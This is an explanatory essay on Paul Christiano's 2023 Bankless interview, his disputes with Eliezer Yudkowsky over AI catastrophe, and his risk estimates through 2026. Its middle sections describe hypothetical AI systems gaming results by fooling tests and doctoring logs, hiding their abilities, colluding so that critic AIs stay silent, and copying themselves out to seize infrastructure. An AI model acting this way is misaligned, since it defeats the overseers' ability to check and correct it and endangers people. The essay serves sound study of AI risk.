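# Paul Christiano's 2023 Bankless Interview and His Answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Case for Doom

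## The Yudkowsky episode and the invitation to Christiano

In April 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview of nearly two hours with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The hosts wanted a second opinion after interviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky in February. Yudkowsky had told them that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that he knew of no good way to prevent it. Christiano, who had worked on the same problem for years, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–20%. The two men share much of the worry, which makes it easier to find the specific steps in the argument where they disagree.

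Christiano told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. An aligned system can still make mistakes. Christiano and Yudkowsky both fear a misaligned system that is very capable, especially a superintelligence, which is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. On Bankless, Yudkowsky used a higher threshold for superintelligence, a system that beats the whole of human civilization.

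Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long this takes and how much warning it gives. Slow is relative here: Christiano told Filan he guessed takeoff would take years, while he expected Yudkowsky to see a good chance of it taking one month. In an AI takeover, AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about them govern the world. People could survive a takeover, so its probability differs from that of extinction.

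### How a crypto show came to AI

Bankless is a crypto education and media company, according to Blockworks' *Bankless Enhances Web3 Push With New 2.0 Launch*. Ryan Sean Adams founded it and co-owns it with David Hoffman, and in spring 2023 the two were also starting a $35 million crypto venture fund. In keeping with the company's name, Hoffman keeps 99% of his wealth outside banks and in Ethereum, the blockchain network, according to his Blockworks profile, *David Hoffman*.

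The show came to AI more or less by accident. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the hosts planned an episode about it that would end with the ways AI might intersect with crypto. They never got to crypto, and Adams said that by the time those questions came up, it felt pointless to ask them. He recorded an introduction warning off listeners who were not ready for an existential crisis, and compared Yudkowsky to a doctor who is honest about a terminal illness.

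Crypto donors, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had already given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. Bankless pledged MIRI 10% of the proceeds from a digital collectible of the episode.

Two months later, Hoffman gave subscribers a more considered reason in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. Bankless had always been about coordination, he wrote, and AI alignment was perhaps the largest "moloch-trap" that people would face in their lifetimes. The term is slang for a situation in which each party acts sensibly for itself, but together they produce a result that nobody wants. This argument fits Yudkowsky's account, in which the labs press ahead partly because Microsoft and Google don't want to lose to each other.

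Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), episode 159, came out on 20 February, and Yudkowsky returned soon afterwards to answer listeners' questions. The episode reached well beyond the show's usual audience. Readers posted *Full Transcript* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, explaining that the podcast had "gotten a lot of traction". The economist Robin Hanson appeared in episode 167, Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), dated 15 April. Episode 168, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), was released to paying subscribers on 22 April and to everyone else on 24 April. The hosts continued with the subject in episode 177, Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy*.

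### Yudkowsky's argument

Asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT, Yudkowsky said "zero", because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. His argument is about its successors. He made it in conversation, with many detours, but it rests on five premises.

1. Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a huge set of numbers little by little so that the system scores better on some measure. Yudkowsky holds that this shapes behavior in situations like those in training and gives developers no control over what the system ends up caring about. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for one thing, spreading their genes, and the result was a species that had no concept of a gene until its scientists found one, that uses condoms, and that likes ice cream better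 than anything in its ancestral diet. The analogy does establish that optimizing hard for a goal need not produce a mind with that goal. How often the two come apart is something a single example can't settle. The difficulty, for Yudkowsky, begins long before the finer points of ethics. He doubts that anyone could get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect, because a system able to invent the technology for that job would be powerful enough to do almost anything. Some listeners suggested that AI would pick up human values from human writing. He allowed that such a system would probably understand people, but said that nobody knew how to put that understanding in charge of its plans.

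2. Capability can pass human level quickly. Yudkowsky expected some lab to cross a threshold, most obviously the point at which an AI can write the next AI, after which progress feeds on itself. He cited the board game Go, where programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. A year later the company DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from scratch, without human examples, in days. None of these programs improved itself, he pointed out, so one that did might move faster still. Go is a friendly case, though. The rules never change and a program can play itself as often as its owners like, which is not true of most science or engineering. Yudkowsky was much less sure of the date than of the speed: it could be three years, he said, or fifteen. What he would commit to was an order of events, in which superintelligence kills everyone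 before weaker AI systems have killed a million people.

3. A misaligned superintelligence would have reason and means to kill everyone. The reason is indifference. People are "made of atoms that it can use for something else", in his phrase, and a system whose goals leave people out has no cause to spare them. He compared it with the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win, and by the same logic a world with living people in it is a position that a superintelligence could improve on by its own lights. As to means, he described an AI that emails orders to laboratories that make DNA and proteins, pays some unwitting person to mix what arrives in the post, and builds up from there to microscopic machines that multiply in the open and kill everyone in the same second. This was a minimum, he said, since he had thought of it himself.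 Hoffman objected that the story depends on technology nobody has. Yudkowsky answered that a smarter system would invent it, which puts the weight back on how far capability can go, and how soon. And why wouldn't the AI just leave Earth and let people be? It could if it cared about them even slightly, he said, but getting it to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care completely.

4. A failure on the first such system leaves no second try. Scientists usually learn that a problem is hard by failing at it. The founders of AI hoped in 1955 to make substantial progress with ten researchers in two months, and their successors needed almost seventy years of failure and repair to reach ChatGPT. Yudkowsky thought alignment would yield to the same treatment, given fifty years and unlimited retries. A failed superintelligence, however, kills the people who would have learned from it.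 He asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from laundry detergent, and that the pile spits out gold as it grows, until at some size that nobody can calculate it ignites the atmosphere. Adams asked why good AIs could not fight the bad ones. There would be none, Yudkowsky replied, because the first very powerful AI would come before anyone knew how to make a good one.

5. The field is not on course to solve this in time. Far more human ingenuity was going into making AI capable than into aligning it, as Yudkowsky saw things, and the capability researchers also had the easier task. MIRI's own lines of research had mostly not panned out. He did not think that money would fix this, since nobody knew how to spend it well, and he thought people who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. He also dismissed the idea of asking an AI to solve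 alignment. Anyone who could trust the answer would already have an aligned AI, and checking the answer would be hard, much harder than checking a claim about the strength of a material. That bears directly on Christiano, whose own research program leans on AI help in supervising AI.

Near-certainty that everyone dies requires all five premises. If alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks, a fast takeoff need not be a disaster. If takeoff is slow, people may get to retry after all, on systems too weak to kill them. Someone who gave each premise 90% and treated them as independent would arrive at 59%, which is frightening but far from certain. The premises are clearly not independent (a fast takeoff makes it less likely that the field finishes in time, for instance), so the joint probability could be much higher. Even so, being nearly certain of the conclusion requires being very confident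 in every premise. Yudkowsky told the hosts that a good outcome would look like him being wrong, but added that when people make a mistake in building their first rocket, it rarely makes the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

Hanson, who had been debating Yudkowsky for more than a decade, told Bankless that the scenario depends on several unlikely assumptions: one system finds a huge and general way to improve itself, its owners notice nothing, and its goals change beyond recognition. He did expect humanity's descendants, including artificial ones, to end up with values quite unlike ours, but mainly through trade, competition and lawful change.

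### Christiano in April 2023

Yudkowsky sent the hosts to Christiano near the end of the February episode, when Adams, still in the role of the patient, asked which other doctors he should consult. Yudkowsky named Christiano first, as the person who "actually holds a coherent technical view" and disagrees with him. He said most other dissenters in the field were to some extent repeating their misunderstandings of Christiano. He warned that Christiano, who unlike him does not write Harry Potter fan fiction, would have a harder time explaining himself in concrete terms. He also named Hanson, along with the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper.

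Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He was the first author of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the founding paper of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare samples of a system's behavior and pick the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system toward behavior that the reward model scores highly. The human labor was cheap, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage. RLHF teaches a system to produce what people rate highly, but their ratings stop being a good guide once the work is too hard for them to judge.

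OpenAI went on to use RLHF in ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky, in the session with listeners, called it the key idea behind the product. So Christiano came to the interview with some responsibility for the technology that had alarmed the hosts. His colleagues disagreed about whether RLHF had made the world safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on it between 2017 and 2020 and replied to people who thought it had done harm overall. Later that year, the first topic listed for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* was whether he regretted inventing RLHF.

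By 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He was also advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He took the danger from AI seriously, and in June 2022 he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, partly in response to an essay in which Yudkowsky listed the reasons he expected AI to be lethal. Christiano began with the points on which they agreed. He wrote that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this was much more likely than humanity killing itself with some destructive physical technology. He also wrote that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, perhaps with no clear alarm beforehand, and that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed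 about the risk.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI might lead to disaster and how likely that was. Christiano had described to Filan a world in which people hand nearly all important mental work to AI, as though everyone alive had ten bad employees, and then find that they cannot take it back. Because he took the danger seriously, he could go through Yudkowsky's argument with the hosts and say which parts he accepted. A guest who thought the whole subject was science fiction could have reassured them only by asking them to ignore Yudkowsky.

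The hosts wanted reassurance. Bankless (2023) sold a collectible for this episode too, describing the hosts as "on a mission to calm our fears on AI". According to Bankless, they prepared to ask Christiano how big, how hard, and how solvable the alignment problem is.

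## Where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree

Christiano accepts some of the worst parts of Yudkowsky's case. Ten months before the interview, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist. He saw very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market wouldn't force them to solve it in time. On Bankless, he said that if all the world's AI systems were trying to kill us, they "would definitely kill us", as Fortune (2023) reported. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how suddenly such systems would arrive, how they would come to threaten people, how much researchers could learn beforehand,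 and how sure anyone can be.

### Speed

"Eliezer is into this extremely fast transformation once you develop AI," Christiano told the hosts, according to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. He called his own view a little less extreme and described a more gradual process in which change keeps accelerating.

The two men had argued about this in writing in September 2021, starting from a 2018 essay in which Christiano proposed a test. If takeoff is slow, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very strange to live through. Yudkowsky's main forecast was instead that growth would stay around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

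Christiano argues from incentives. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already be very valuable. If investors will fund a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have profited by spending half as much on a system that only transforms it. He thinks most technologies have developed this way, with poor first versions and a whole industry making small improvements by the time the technology matters.

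Yudkowsky objected that slightly worse technology doesn't necessarily have only slightly smaller effects. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Feedback can also turn a tiny difference into an enormous one. If each fission in a nuclear pile sets off an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size over 10,000 rounds, whereas an average of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold.

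Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage, and whatever people work to improve tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, arguing that a fairly small change to an ape's brain made metallurgy, nuclear physics and everything else possible at once, so such changes can be found whatever the goal of the search.

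Christiano and Yudkowsky could put numbers on their disagreement in the case of Go, a board game that Yudkowsky would bring up again on Bankless. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the old rate but took about five. Christiano first called this five or six years ahead of schedule, then worked through the figures and raised his guess to about ten. He still didn't think it hurt his case, because hardly anyone had been investing in Go. He argued that jumps happen in small fields, where a newcomer can bring a better idea and a much bigger budget, and that AI as a whole was no longer a small field.

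The record of how important technologies usually develop favors Christiano, but only as a tendency. He treated it that way himself, and in the discussion around the debate he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test. Yudkowsky spotted a weakness in that test. Regulators and habit hold back the economy, so output could stay on trend while the systems inside laboratories improve rapidly. Steady growth would therefore not prove that people had time to react. A slow takeoff would not make misaligned AI harmless either. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the basic danger has almost nothing to do with speed, though a fast takeoff makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

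### One system or many

Christiano said on Bankless that if AI kills people, it will most likely be after "we have deployed a lot of AI everywhere" (as quoted by Fortune), rather than because AI "comes out of the blue and kills everyone". He had already described this scenario in detail in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a workshop talk dated six days after the Yudkowsky episode.

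Christiano's scenario begins with AI systems successfully running factories and data centers, writing most of the world's code and handling complicated lawsuits. They would also fight a war if one broke out. Few people understand these operations in detail, which Christiano doesn't think is bad in itself. He said he couldn't explain an Amazon warehouse today. But people who can't follow how a system makes decisions have to judge it by results, so developers train it on results. People are also too slow to catch bad AI systems themselves, so they rely on other AI systems to do it. Eventually the world's AI systems could take over if they all acted together. Christiano expects them to have that ability even in the futures he is optimistic about, where they don't want to take over.

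Training on results is one thing that could lead AI systems to act against people. Suppose a person scores a system's code after seeing how it runs. The system can raise its score by writing better code, but also by fooling the tests, doctoring the logs or tampering with the server so that nobody can work out what happened. If people catch it and mark it down, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to prevent anyone from ever marking it down, in the extreme case by removing the people who give the scores. Christiano said it was unclear which of these training would produce.

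A single rebel would fail in such a world, since the other systems would stop it or raise the alarm. The danger is that many systems share the same flaw and the same opportunity to rebel. Christiano compared the situation to a human revolt, in which joining makes sense only if enough others join too. If a takeover requires 90 out of 100 systems to defect, a handful of defectors would achieve nothing, and the rest have reason to keep obeying. If ten are enough, a few odd incidents could persuade the rest that people are about to lose control, which would give them reason to join. A war could trigger this by making it harder for people to notice trouble and intervene.

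An audience member objected that a power grid failure could already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano agreed that dependence on machines is unremarkable. He thought people would probably have been OK if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on them at once. How much the most sophisticated systems could do with such an opportunity changes over time.

Yudkowsky doubts that the world gets that far. In 2021 he argued that officials would keep many useful systems out of the economy, so an AI able to get around the officials might well arrive before the others had spread. The AI he described on Bankless would not need an economy full of other AI systems, because it could start with only some mail-order biology and an unwitting helper. Christiano finds this kind of story hard to believe because it leaves out so much. He wrote in 2022 that by the time one system could overpower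 humanity with microscopic machines, slightly weaker ones would have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed research. He also thinks a system waiting for a chance to act would have trouble hiding its abilities, since developers keep whatever performs impressively and train away the rest.

Christiano's route needs fewer inventions than Yudkowsky's, but it needs a great many systems to fail together, which is the part most open to doubt. He called the outcome fairly plausible rather than very likely. His route should also give people more warning, though it is unclear how much. In 2022 he guessed that less than a year might separate a world in which AI is only doing research from one with "killer robots everywhere".

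### Learning before the critical moment

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must align the first dangerous system correctly on the first try. But he complains that Yudkowsky moves from this to a different claim, that researchers can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano says they can, for example, build small models of the failures they fear and measure how well they understand what goes on inside a system. He also doesn't expect developers to train a weak AI and then suddenly have to trust a brilliant one, because they will keep training as the systems improve.

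Christiano also disputes the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky used in February. He thinks breeding is closer to what developers do, because they choose what to select for. In his view, people bred over many generations to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of human behavior we know. He grants that this could break down in minds far beyond ours.

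Yudkowsky replies that the systems available for study have the wrong problems. He told the listeners that stopping a chatbot from threatening its users only looks related to aligning a superintelligence. He also thinks people may misread the evidence when it comes. In 2021 he imagined an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the actions its operators would object to. He predicted that the operators would congratulate themselves on having such a good AI.

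Christiano raised nearly the same worry in his talk. He warned that if developers respond to every small rebellion by training it away, the systems may learn that a rebellion has to be big to succeed. He expected that if the danger was real, laboratories would probably find fairly compelling evidence of it in advance, but he was much less sure that anyone would stop. So the two are closer here than they sound. Both think people might ignore the warnings, but Christiano has more faith that researchers who pay attention can use them.

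Christiano also expects AI to do some of the alignment research. He argued in 2022 that AI systems should be able to suggest ideas for alignment and find faults in them well before they can double the pace of AI research. Yudkowsky told listeners that alignment is close to the worst job to give an AI, because it involves computers, human nature and clever adversaries all at once. If he had to get help from an AI, he would ask for something narrower, such as the chemistry of nanotechnology. Christiano answers that in nearly every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

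Sometimes, though, even checking an AI's work is too hard for a person alone, and RLHF becomes unreliable. Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to address this, often by using other AI systems to help people supervise the work. It was the subject of the interview's longest chapter, which runs twelve minutes according to Bankless's timestamps.

Suppose an AI submits a 50,000-line program that no engineer has time to read. A second AI, rewarded in training for finding faults, reports that line 31,207 sends users' passwords to an outside address. The engineer reads the few lines around it, confirms the complaint, then lowers the program's score and raises the critic's. Over many rounds, training favors critics that make correct objections and programs in which they can't find real faults, while the engineer only has to judge disputes about small pieces of code.

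Yudkowsky expects capable AI systems to cooperate against checks in which one AI critiques another. Christiano replies that the method needn't rely on the critic having its own reason to help, because developers can keep searching until they find one that raises compelling objections. But training can't penalize a fault that every critic keeps quiet about and no person notices. Christiano has admitted a related limit, that most methods known in 2022 seemed unable to go beyond questions people could have answered themselves with much more computing power.

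Christiano also wrote in the same 2022 post that people make mistakes when they judge work, and that an AI trained on their judgments will eventually learn the mistakes instead of the behavior they wanted. A critic trained on engineers' judgments might learn which complaints engineers tend to believe, true or not.

### Confidence

In a 2023 online discussion of his estimates, Christiano wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem AI takeover would turn out to be. Nobody had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default outcome, but he had just as little sympathy for people who were confident that the problem was imaginary or easy to fix. He thought too much was unknown, including whether AI systems would learn to fake good behavior and whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones.

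Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from watching people fail. He told listeners that most newcomers to alignment invent the same few bad solutions, and he compared hoping for a breakthrough to hoping that the body will recover from stage-four cancer. Christiano thinks this is weak evidence because society had put very little effort into the problem, and he doubted that MIRI could have solved most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

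Christiano also argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions deserved so much trust, Yudkowsky should be able to out-predict other people on some question that would be settled before the end of the world. The two spent much of the 2021 debate looking for such a bet. Yudkowsky compared the demand to asking for early signs of global warming in the days of *Homo erectus*. He could be right, since a sudden change might come without early signs. But then the years before it can't count as evidence for his view either, and his near-certainty has to rest on the arguments alone. Of the four disputes, this is where Christiano's side looks strongest to me, though not knowing whether most people will die isn't much comfort.

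### What had changed by late 2026

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the host described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest. By September 2026, Christiano thought developers might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that better training methods could then produce more and better automated researchers, who would find better training methods. This loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

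In November 2026, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Mowshowitz remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

The dispute over speed has narrowed the most. In 2021 Christiano said he would be very surprised if AI went from being much slower than people at improving AI to an explosion in under a year. His six-month period, however, starts only once AI can do all of the research, so the two periods have different starting points. He still treats the explosion as a possibility, not a certainty.

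Christiano's and Yudkowsky's accounts of how catastrophe would happen have also moved closer. In Christiano's new scenario, as Häggström (2026) describes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the American government. Many systems still act together, as in the 2023 interview, but the takeover can now happen before the economy runs on AI.

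The argument over learning in time remains unresolved, and there is less time left to settle it. By Patel's account, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the answer during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called this plan circular.

Christiano and Yudkowsky now agree that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably be disastrous. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that building it in that state would be lethally dangerous. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. He joined OpenAI's board because he believes the company could significantly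 reduce the risk. Yudkowsky said on Bankless in 2023 that if he ran OpenAI, he would stop the hype, close off the research and look for systems that are easier to align, but he expected that to fail as well.

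## What Christiano's probabilities measured

Christiano gave the Bankless hosts two probabilities that seem to be for different outcomes. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes the first as a "10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover [with] many, most humans dead" and the second as "more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Christiano seems to have used "doom" for any future that goes permanently wrong because of AI, whether or not most people die, which would explain the higher figure.

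Listeners had good reason to be confused. According to TechRadar, the hosts had brought up an "Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", and in Yudkowsky's scenario nobody survives. The 10–20% figure is also ambiguous because an editor added the bracketed "with". Christiano may have meant 10–20% for any takeover and then mentioned the deaths as a likely result.

On 27 April 2023, three days after the episode's general release, Christiano published a post setting out his views on "doom". He told a commenter that he wrote it largely because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. He didn't name the podcast, but the timing fits Bankless. One well-informed reader, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano put it closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their estimates were so close.

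### The arithmetic of April 2023

The post distinguishes people dying from people having a bad future, both of which "doom" can mean. It also distinguishes an AI takeover from other harms AI could cause, such as more destructive wars. Christiano then gives three total probabilities.

Christiano put 22% on an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points are for a takeover by systems that people build, including any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 are for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, some of which eventually do.

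Christiano put a 20% probability on more than half of humanity dying within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. An AI takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of that, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.

He put 46% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without a takeover, and 15 for other permanent mistakes during a period of very fast technological change. His examples of these other mistakes included people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

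Adding the three totals together would count some futures twice. Split into outcomes that exclude each other, they look like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover, most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, most people live | 11% |
| No takeover, most people die | 9% |
| No takeover, most people live, future ruined some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first four rows add up to the 46% probability of a ruined future. That total consists of a 20% probability that most people die and a 26% probability that most people survive, so most people survive in more than half of the futures that Christiano counted as ruined.

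The table is more precise than Christiano's views. Its takeover total has no deadline, while the other two totals do, but he told a reader that almost all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the ten-year risk from the total. He also admitted to a shortcut in the third row, which counts the death of most people as an irreversibly ruined future, as if it were extinction, even though humanity might recover from losing 60% of its members. The 54% in the last row includes bad futures that aren't permanent, so it isn't the chance of a good future. One commenter's example was an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years and then gives way to something better.

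The 50-50 chance Christiano gave in the interview clearly corresponds to his written figure of 46%. His 10–20% is harder to match. If he meant a takeover that kills most people, the written figure is 11%, near the bottom of that range. If he meant any takeover by systems that people build, it is 15%, in the middle, while his total for takeover, 22%, falls just outside. Which one he meant hardly matters, because these figures differ by less than his own answers vary from day to day.

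Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having seen new evidence. In odds, those answers range from two to one against to two to one in favor. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Rounding to one significant figure already turns 46% into 50%, and half a figure is coarser still, perhaps enough to tell 10% from 30% but not 11% from 15%. The second digits in his estimates mostly help the parts add up.

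Christiano also said that only one of the guesses, the 15% for takeover by systems people build, was really related to his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to it, and he recommended deferring even less to the others, which he said came from someone who had "thought about it a bit in passing". The 15% didn't depend much on current alignment research.

### Why people might survive, and what happens if nobody tries

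Christiano estimated that most people would die in about half of all takeovers. He thought people might survive mainly because the AI systems could care about them a little. The systems might have picked up some ordinary morality, or have complicated, messy values that partly concern people. He also found it plausible that AI systems would spare people as part of a kind of bargain with distant agents they can never contact, because they expect agents who reason as they do to show similar restraint.

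A system that cared only slightly about people might still leave them alone, since a system in control of the whole planet would give up only a small share of its resources by doing so. But if Yudkowsky is right that making an AI care slightly is as hard as making it care completely, Christiano's estimate of one half is far too optimistic. Christiano's messy values are at least a plausible way for a failed attempt at alignment to partly work, though nobody has shown that the part that works would include keeping people alive. A system might also let people die out without killing them. Christiano said he hadn't thought deeply about the question. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he should work on, because a world run by AI systems that don't care much about people looked bad for people in any case.

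All of these estimates assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. When a commenter asked what would happen if nobody tried, Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems people build at about 50%, compared with 15% with realistic efforts. He therefore expected those efforts to prevent about 70% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen. If the neglect never ended and nothing else went wrong first, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, maybe 80–90%. But he didn't think "no effort" was fully coherent. A company that fixes a deceptive model because customers complain is making some effort, and Christiano thought that firms wanting a good product, with modestly worried staff, might solve the problem without any new policy.

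The commenter had put the risk at 95% or more if governance efforts prove insufficient, while Christiano's 50% was for a world with no such efforts at all. Although these scenarios differ slightly, Christiano thought the gap showed a real disagreement. He suggested that someone confident that takeover is a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

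### Are numbers this soft worth having?

Another reader sketched estimates much like Christiano's, with 24% for takeover and 31% for a permanently bad outcome of any kind, and thought the resemblance mostly showed how little information such numbers carry. This reader also gave 33% to the possibility that events wouldn't fit any of the categories, an option missing from Christiano's list. Skeptics of high estimates also worry that errors build up over long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts, and that arguments for disaster may spread more easily than arguments against it. These worries count more heavily against Yudkowsky's near-certainty than against Christiano's 22%, which he would readily revise.

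Christiano largely agreed with the criticism. He wrote that the numbers were meant to quantify and communicate his beliefs, and that they didn't come from a calibrated model. In the comments, he said they didn't add much beyond quantifying his basic stance. He gave almost the same warning when he published new estimates in September 2026, saying that they reflected his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was.

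This is a sound defense of using numbers at all. A person who calls a takeover "a serious possibility" could mean 2% or 60%, and the reader who mistook Christiano's 46% for something near 20% could discover the mistake only because he wrote the number down. The disagreement over 50% and 95% would also have been hard to see in words. But the reply doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, since people can state a bad guess very clearly. The 46% is much weaker evidence of what AI will do than of what Christiano thinks, because humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once and there is no record of similar cases to check the figure against.

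Listeners outside the field may also misunderstand what he means. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. But uncertainty is no reason to relax, since nobody should board a plane if its engineers can't say whether the chance of a crash is 5% or 30%.

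### The estimates of 2026

By September 2026, Christiano was estimating risk over specific periods. In a footnote to his statement on joining OpenAI's board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to between 11% and 12% after three years, so he must have expected the annual risk to rise, averaging about 6% in the second and third years.

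In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying there was a high risk of takeover within three years, Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. He said that after a takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, even the American president, would have as much success as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards. He put the odds of takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers moved as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow things down, but called the risk exceptionally high even if they did.

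He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, a remark that Gibbs (2026) put at the top of her report, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The remark ranks causes of death without giving a probability for any of them. It can be true even if a person's chance of being killed by AI is much less than 50%, as long as that chance is higher than for heart disease, cancer, or any other single cause.

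A few days later he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without slowing down for precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. That month Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, mistakenly quoted Christiano as seeing a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, correctly attributed the words to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research.

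Christiano gave a figure of 15% in both 2023 and 2026, but for different events, so the match doesn't show that his view stayed the same. The first was the chance that AI systems people build would ever take over, and the second was the chance of losing control by September 2029. The 2023 figures for mass death and ruined futures count from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be, while the 2026 figures count from the day he gave them and so also depend on how soon it arrives. The 2026 figures also exclude the wars and dystopias that contributed to the 2023 total of 46%. His 2026 figure of 50% assumes the fastest possible development, so it resembles the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort, but with a three-year limit. Mowshowitz summarized it as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead, and omitted the time limit.

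Christiano's 2023 figures can still be roughly compared with his later estimate. Later in 2023, on Patel's podcast, he gave a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Multiplying the 15% by his 22% for takeover gives about a 3% chance that such AI would arrive by 2030 and take over at some point. He never made this calculation, and it is crude because AI that arrives early may well be more dangerous than AI that arrives late. By September 2026 he put the risk at 15% over a shorter period. His estimate of near-term risk had therefore risen several times over, but most of the increase could have come from expecting the AI sooner rather than from thinking it more dangerous.

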